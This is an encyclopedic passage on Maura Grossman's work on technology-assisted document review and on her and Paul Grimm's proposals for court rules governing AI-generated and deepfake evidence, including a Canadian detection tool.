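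Jones didn't use TAR either. Cohen and others with an interest in the files reviewed them and flagged what they thought was privileged or highly personal, and Jones ruled on those claims. She upheld about 7,400 in whole or part and released more than 1.3 million documents. In the New York Law Journal's *Lessons from Michael Cohen v. United States* (2019), lawyers from Orrick argued that she was right not to rely on software, because a defendant should get the first look at his own files. Maas had estimated that TAR could finish the job in one to two weeks, but he conceded that privilege was harder for it to identify than relevance. Recall of 75 percent may be good enough when a company is searching for documents to hand over, but here it would have given prosecutors a quarter of the privileged ones.

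### Governor Kaine's emails

The Library of Virginia received about 1.5 million emails from Governor Tim Kaine's administration in 2010. Archivists had to pick out those worth keeping permanently and then hold back any that were confidential. They read the emails one at a time and didn't release the first 66,422 until January 2014. Kaine's two successors together sent more than 15 million emails to a department with four archivists, according to the Library of Virginia (2018).

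Grossman and Cormack began working with the library in 2015. The archivist Roger Christman had already classified 401,960 of the emails by hand, so Cormack and Grossman (2017) could replay the job with CAL in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*. Whenever the software selected an email, they gave it Christman's original decision. Where he and the software disagreed, they used a second opinion from Christman, who had reclassified a sample of 2,798 emails at least two years after his first review, without seeing his earlier answers. He later looked a third time at the 901 emails on which his first two answers differed, and they treated his final answers as correct.

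Christman had first decided whether an email fell under a legal hold over the Virginia Tech shooting, then whether an email outside the hold was worth archiving, and finally whether an archived email had to stay restricted.

| Decision | Share he first marked "yes" | Emails read, by hand / with CAL | Recall, by hand / with CAL | Precision, by hand / with CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hold | 5% | 401,960 / 40,522 | 97% / 96% | 91% / 96% |
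| Worth archiving | 38% | 381,819 / 332,410 | 89% / 90% | 84% / 89% |
| Restricted | 18% | 146,594 / 38,048 | 98% / 95% | 75% / 80% |

Average recall was about the same with CAL as with manual review, and precision was five points higher with CAL. CAL greatly reduced the reading for the legal hold but cut it by only 13 percent for archiving, where more than a third of the emails qualified and a reviewer had to read most of the collection. The gain in precision is weaker evidence for the software, since Christman gave a second opinion in the CAL process but not in the manual review. His second answers also helped set the standard for judging both. He was not very consistent, and of the emails he marked for archiving in either of his first two passes, he marked only about 60 percent both times.

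The library then used CAL on emails that nobody had classified. An archivist looked at 45,000 of the 175,000 emails from Kaine's education secretary and found 26,988 to release, which the library published in October 2018. According to the University of Waterloo's *Virginia first state to use technology-assisted review* (2018), no state archive had done this before. The archivist did not open the other 130,000 emails, and neither of the library's accounts includes an estimate of how many of those were worth keeping.

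Other archivists found the method hard to use without help. The Council of State Archivists' *Processing and Preserving Governors Office Emails* (2019) judged Grossman and Cormack's free TAR toolkit "very effective" when its creators and their programmers ran it. Without them, the toolkit had fewer capabilities and no interface for ordinary users, so the reviewers ruled it out for their project.

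### Reviews of COVID-19 research

In 2020 Grossman and Cormack worked with researchers at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto to apply CAL to medical literature for Health Canada and the Canadian Frailty Network. Cormack was the tool's main developer. A systematic review, which gathers and assesses all the studies on a question, can take a team a year or more. The University of Waterloo reported that the group was finishing reviews in about two weeks by combining CAL with a larger team.

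For one of them, *Preventing the transmission of COVID-19 and other coronaviruses in older adults* (2020), Rios, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had ten working days to find out how nursing homes could limit infection. A librarian designed a conventional search of the medical database Embase, and other team members searched sources such as guideline collections by hand. CAL covered the rest, including MEDLINE, preprints and trial registries. The combined searches produced 628 titles and abstracts. Reviewers read 91 papers in full, kept six guidelines and added three from an earlier review. Eight of the nine recommended monitoring staff and residents for symptoms, but all nine scored very low on a standard quality scale because they had been written in a hurry.

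The team met its deadline partly by taking shortcuts, such as having one person screen each abstract instead of the usual two. Rios and colleagues did not compare CAL with an ordinary search of the same sources, and they pooled its results with those of the manual searches. The review therefore shows that CAL was practical in an emergency, but does not measure what it missed. Medical researchers have kept using CAL. *Infection prevention and control measures for Ebola and Marburg disease* ran it several times from different starting studies, to reduce the risk that one starting point would skew the results.

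### Honors

Most of Grossman's honors come from the legal profession and the businesses that serve it. The *ABA Journal*, the American Bar Association's magazine, named her a Legal Rebel in 2016, one of ten people it chose that year as innovators and mavericks. In 2017 the legal research company Fastcase included her in the Fastcase 50, its list of innovators in law. In 2021 Zapproved, which sells e-discovery software, gave her its Shira Scheindlin Lifetime Achievement Award, named after the judge who had cited her 2011 paper.

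Chambers and Partners, a publisher of guides to lawyers, ranked her for e-discovery every year from 2013 to 2020 and quoted admiring peers, including one who called her "the queen of TAR". The Lexology Index's "Client Choice" report for 2026 named her the top e-discovery lawyer for commercial litigation in Canada. These rankings are good evidence of her reputation among people who hire or work with e-discovery lawyers, but not of whether her methods work.

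Her academic honors are fewer. Osgoode gave her a Faculty Teaching Award in 2020, one of eight awards for teaching or service that year, after nominations praising how she made students defend their answers. The University of Waterloo's *Maura R. Grossman receives 2020 Faculty Teaching Award* (2020) quotes one writer who found it rare to meet a professor who "refuses to let you slink away with your answer". In 2019 the organizers of a joint project between TREC and two similar evaluation programs chose her and Cormack's 2017 TREC entries as results for other researchers to try to reproduce, which is a more telling compliment to a scientist than a place on a list.

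## AI-generated evidence: the work with Paul Grimm and the Canadian detection project

Paul Grimm was a federal magistrate judge and then a district judge in Maryland. He is now a professor at Duke University's law school and directs its Bolch Judicial Institute. He and Grossman knew each other's work through e-discovery. He had decided *Victor Stanley*, the 2008 case about untested keywords, and had commented on a draft of her 2011 paper with Cormack. Her CV lists a 2019 appointment as special master in *MAO-MSO Recovery II v. GEICO*. The docket number includes Grimm's initials, so he probably appointed her.

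In *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (2021), Grimm, Grossman and Cormack asked what a party should have to show before a court relies on the output of an AI system. Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party authenticate such output, or show that it is what the party says it is, with proof that the system "produces an accurate result". Grossman and Grimm think accuracy is too loose a test, because a broken watch is accurate twice a day. They and Cormack preferred the scientific terms "valid", for a system that correctly measures what it is meant to measure, and "reliable", for one that gives the same or nearly the same result in the same circumstances.

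To test for both, the three suggested borrowing from Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses, and from the questions judges ask about scientific testimony under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision. A judge would ask whether anyone independent has tested the system, and whether other specialists have reviewed the method and generally accept it. The judge would also ask how often the system makes mistakes and whether the people running it followed standard procedures.

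### Acknowledged and unacknowledged evidence

Grossman and Grimm wrote about generative AI in litigation in *The GPTJudge* (2023). In *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (2025), they divided AI evidence into two kinds. Evidence such as a facial-recognition match is acknowledged when all sides agree that an AI system produced it. Evidence is unacknowledged when one side presents it as a genuine record of events and the other calls it a deepfake, a convincing fake made with AI. The questions from 2021 suit a facial-recognition match, but they don't help a judge facing a disputed recording, because the party offering it denies that AI was involved.

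Other institutions now use the distinction. The National Center for State Courts uses both terms in its bench cards, which are short guides for trial judges. One is titled *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence*. The federal committee that drafts evidence rules divides the subject in much the same way.

Some disputes over acknowledged AI-generated evidence have little to do with error rates, though. In *State v. Horcasitas*, an Arizona appeals court vacated a criminal sentence because the judge had relied on an AI-generated depiction of the dead victim, a problem that better testing of the system would not have fixed. The technology lawyer Evan Brown discussed the case in October 2026 in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026).

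### Why convincing fakes strain Rule 901

The standard for authentication is low. Under Rule 901(a), the party offering an item needs only enough evidence "to support a finding" that it is genuine. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the item is more likely genuine than not. If so, the jury settles any dispute over authenticity.

Grossman and Grimm illustrate this with a threatening voicemail. The plaintiff says the defendant left it and testifies that she knows his voice, which is normally enough. But someone with a sample of his speech, perhaps from a YouTube video, could type the threat into a voice-cloning program and get a recording that sounds like him, so the plaintiff could be honestly mistaken.

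They describe how a fake voice misled people at a Maryland high school in 2023. A recording seemed to catch the principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. He received death threats, and the school put him on leave. The recording had spread through an email. Months later, investigators traced that email to the school's athletic director, and forensic experts found signs of AI in the recording.

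Suppose the defendant in the voicemail case has an expert who found signs of cloning. Each side has enough evidence to persuade a reasonable jury, so the judge normally has to let the jury decide. Grossman and Grimm call this a "catch 22", because jurors must listen to the threat to decide whether to ignore it. They cite research suggesting that jurors may be unable to disregard a recording even if they conclude it is probably fake.

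Under Rule 403, judges can already exclude evidence as unfairly prejudicial, but only when the danger of unfair prejudice *substantially* outweighs its value as proof. A recorded threat is powerful proof if it's real, so a defendant will rarely meet that test.

It is also unclear whether a judge may apply Rule 403 before the jury has decided if the voicemail is authentic. Grossman and Grimm find some support in *Huddleston v. United States*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a man accused of selling stolen goods. The Court held that a judge could let jurors hear about his earlier sales of televisions without first deciding whether the televisions were stolen, but could still exclude the evidence as unfairly prejudicial. Grossman and Grimm concede that another court might find *Huddleston* irrelevant to deepfakes.

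### Their proposal, applied to the voicemail

They propose a new Rule 901(c) with two steps. First, the party challenging an item must show that a jury could reasonably find that someone used AI to fabricate or alter it. If the challenger succeeds, the judge admits the item only if the party offering it shows that its value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect on the challenger. The judge makes that decision before the jury hears anything.

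If the defendant's lawyer says only that anyone can clone a voice, the challenge fails and the ordinary rules apply. If the lawyer brings the expert's findings, the plaintiff has to justify using the voicemail. The judge would probably admit it if phone records show a call from the defendant's number at the right time and of the right length, because the records make the voicemail stronger proof. The judge could keep it out if the plaintiff has only her own recognition of the voice and the threat is graphic.

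Grossman and Grimm took the balancing test from Rule 609(a)(1)(B), which covers when jurors may hear about a criminal defendant's past convictions, partly because judges already know it. That advantage may not last, because in May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended a stricter test, under which a conviction's value as proof would have to *substantially* outweigh its prejudicial effect.

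The same committee, a group of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal evidence rules, considered Grossman and Grimm's Rule 901(c) in November 2024 but did not adopt it. Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts for the committee, had written an alternative that began with their wording and changed the second step. The committee's current draft follows Capra's approach:

| | What the challenger must show | What the party offering the voicemail must show |
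|---|---|---|
| Current Rule 901 | Nothing | A reasonable jury could find it genuine |
| Grossman and Grimm's Rule 901(c) | A reasonable jury could find that AI fabricated or altered it | Its value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect |
| Committee's draft Rule 901(c) | A reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated it, in whole or part | It is more likely than not genuine |

The difference matters in close cases. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the voicemail is real. It passes the committee's test however inflammatory it is, although the defendant could still object under Rule 403. The judge could exclude it under Grossman and Grimm's test. If the judge puts the chance at 40 percent, the voicemail fails the committee's test, but the judge might admit it under Grossman and Grimm's if it is important and not very inflammatory.

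Grossman and Grimm call Capra's version a significant improvement on the current rules but doubt that judges can apply it well, because non-experts, including judges, are poor at spotting fakes and an expert won't always be available. They believe their own test is more workable because it lets a judge consider everything in the case, including corroboration. But a judge could consider corroboration under Capra's test too. Their test also requires a judge to estimate how likely the evidence is to be real, since a fake voicemail, for example, proves nothing about what the defendant said. Capra's test has the advantage of making that estimate an explicit requirement.

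### Whether courts need a new rule

The main objection is that existing rules are working. Brown's article concerns *State v. Amyda*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided on October 9, 2026. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, clothing and body, and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The police never recovered the device that made the video and could not establish the file's history. The defense argued that AI could have fabricated the video and pointed to well-known deepfakes, but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this one. The court upheld the conviction, holding that the woman's testimony was enough to authenticate the video and that speculation did not raise a genuine question about its authenticity.

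*Amyda* shows that judges can reject an unsupported claim of fakery without a new rule. Grossman and Grimm's proposal would have led to the same result, because the defense could not have satisfied its first step. The case therefore doesn't test the situation that worries them, in which both sides have real evidence. It does point to a weakness in both versions of Rule 901(c), which is that a challenger may need the original device or file to find signs of fabrication, and sometimes nobody has it.

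Court disputes over deepfakes have been rare. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 respondents said they had dealt with deepfake issues, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. A witness at the committee's January 2026 hearing noted that a committee memo from November 2025 had found no reported case discussing a deepfake offered as evidence (U.S. Courts, 2026). But a California trial court had already decided at least one such case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, in September 2025. A 2026 federal appeals opinion, available on FindLaw, describes it as apparently one of the first cases of deepfake video evidence.

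Grossman says the problem is not hypothetical. In a March 2026 interview, *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework* (Wilbur, 2026), she said that she and Grimm had tracked American cases involving enhanced video, AI-generated avatars and virtual reconstructions. Most of those seem to involve evidence whose use of AI was disclosed, so they do little to show that courts need a deepfake rule. The custody disputes she has heard of, in which one parent offers a recording of the other screaming at the children, are more relevant. She conceded that few written Canadian decisions have dealt with the technology. Published decisions probably understate the problem, since courts don't rule on whether evidence is fake when nobody suspects it, but nobody knows by how much.

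Grossman and Grimm's stronger argument is that changing a federal evidence rule takes at least three years and often five or six, so a committee that waits for many cases will act years too late. The committee's answer is to perfect a draft now and hold it until courts need it. That would save drafting time, but the rule would still have to go out for public comment and then be approved by the committee's parent body, then the Judicial Conference, and then the Supreme Court before going to Congress.

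### Rule 707 and acknowledged evidence

For evidence that a party acknowledges is AI-generated, Grossman and Grimm proposed a smaller change: replacing "accurate" in Rule 901(b)(9) with "valid and reliable". The party could authenticate the evidence by describing the software and training data and showing that they produced valid and reliable results in that instance, but it could also use another method.

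The committee drafted a mandatory rule instead. Proposed Rule 707 covers AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, when no expert presents it in court. For example, a party might offer a facial-recognition match through a witness who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. The party would have to meet Rule 702's standards for experts by satisfying the judge that the output will help the jury, rests on enough data and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied.

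This puts Rule 707 close to the argument of the 2021 article and makes it stricter than Grossman and Grimm's own draft. Their amendment includes good questions about a system, but it belongs to a rule on authentication, which is an easy standard to meet. According to the committee's notes on Rule 707, satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) would not be enough to get the output admitted.

The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 written responses, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules on experts cover sophisticated computer analysis, as reported in LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*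 (2026). Many others objected that the term "machine-generated" in the first version was too broad.

In May 2026 the committee narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence and added a requirement for advance notice. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system works, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee decided not to send this version out for comment until specialists had examined it.

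Neither rule is in force in late 2026, and the committee has not decided whether courts need them. It scheduled an October symposium on that question, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law estimated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect in any form. The committee's position in May was that a Rule 901(c) amendment was not warranted "at least for now".

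In the meantime, Grossman and Grimm want judges to set early deadlines for disclosing and challenging AI evidence, and to rule on it well before trial. They also think a party that relies on an AI system should have to let its opponent examine how the developer trained and tested it, under a confidentiality order if necessary. In their view, someone who offers a disputed recording should either let an opponent's expert search the phone it came from or withdraw the recording.

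### A detection tool for Canadian courts

All this assumes that somebody can examine the evidence. Grossman and Grimm admit that many people can't afford an expert, and suggest that specialists might volunteer or courts might set up a fund. In Canada, Grossman is working on a cheaper form of help. She and Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto direct a project to build a verification tool specifically for courts, according to CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content*. The project is part of the Canadian AI Safety Institute Research Program at CIFAR and has C$700,000 for two years from November 2025.

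The tool is meant to be free and open-source, for use by anyone from judges and clerks to people without lawyers. Grossman told Wilbur that highly skilled forgers might still evade it, but that a judge hearing a family dispute could use it to check "a simple recording" for fabrication or tampering. She wants each result to come with a level of certainty and the reasons for it, such as odd shadows or a time stamp that doesn't fit. The team plans to hold contests in which outsiders try to get forgeries past the tool.

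To train the tool, the researchers are pairing real documents and images with closely matched fakes. In June 2026 Kelly McConvey and ten colleagues, including Grossman and Bagheri, released a dataset called the CIFAR Synthetic Evidence Corpus, according to the research aggregator PulseAugur. They built it because AI models are getting better at producing realistic documents. *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence* (McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), also by members of the team, covers photographs. Audio is due later, although Grossman explains the problem with two audio examples, the voicemail and the custody recordings.

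*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), a separate study from Montréal, gives an idea of how hard detection is. The researchers collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in everyday disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They had an AI model describe each one and gave the descriptions to six image generators, which produced 1,200 fakes. They then asked 136 members of the public and four general-purpose AI models to tell real from fake.

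The people were right 64.8 percent of the time overall but did no better than chance on fakes from the two strongest generators. The AI models never called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9 percent of the fakes from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, one of those two generators.

A judge could therefore take it seriously when one of these models flags an image as fake, but should give almost no weight to a pass. Suppose a court receives 100 real photographs and 100 fakes from that generator. A model that performed as these did would pass all the real ones and about 94 of the fakes, so an image it passed would have only a 52 percent chance of being real. Asking a second model would add little, because the four tended to make the same mistakes. People made different mistakes, so Tan and colleagues recommended combining trained human reviewers with AI screening and secure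 records of where an image came from.

The study tested general-purpose models, some of which have since been replaced by newer versions. A tool trained on matched pairs of real and fake evidence may do better. But the results support Grossman's insistence on a stated level of confidence, since a user could easily mistake "no sign of fakery" for "genuine". She told Thomson Reuters that courts can't yet rely on automated detection tools. Watermarks aren't a simple answer either, because people can remove them from fakes or add them to real files to cause confusion.

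The tool will also have to meet the standards Grossman helped set out in 2021. If someone offers its result in court, that result will itself be acknowledged AI-generated evidence, and the other side can ask how often the tool is wrong.
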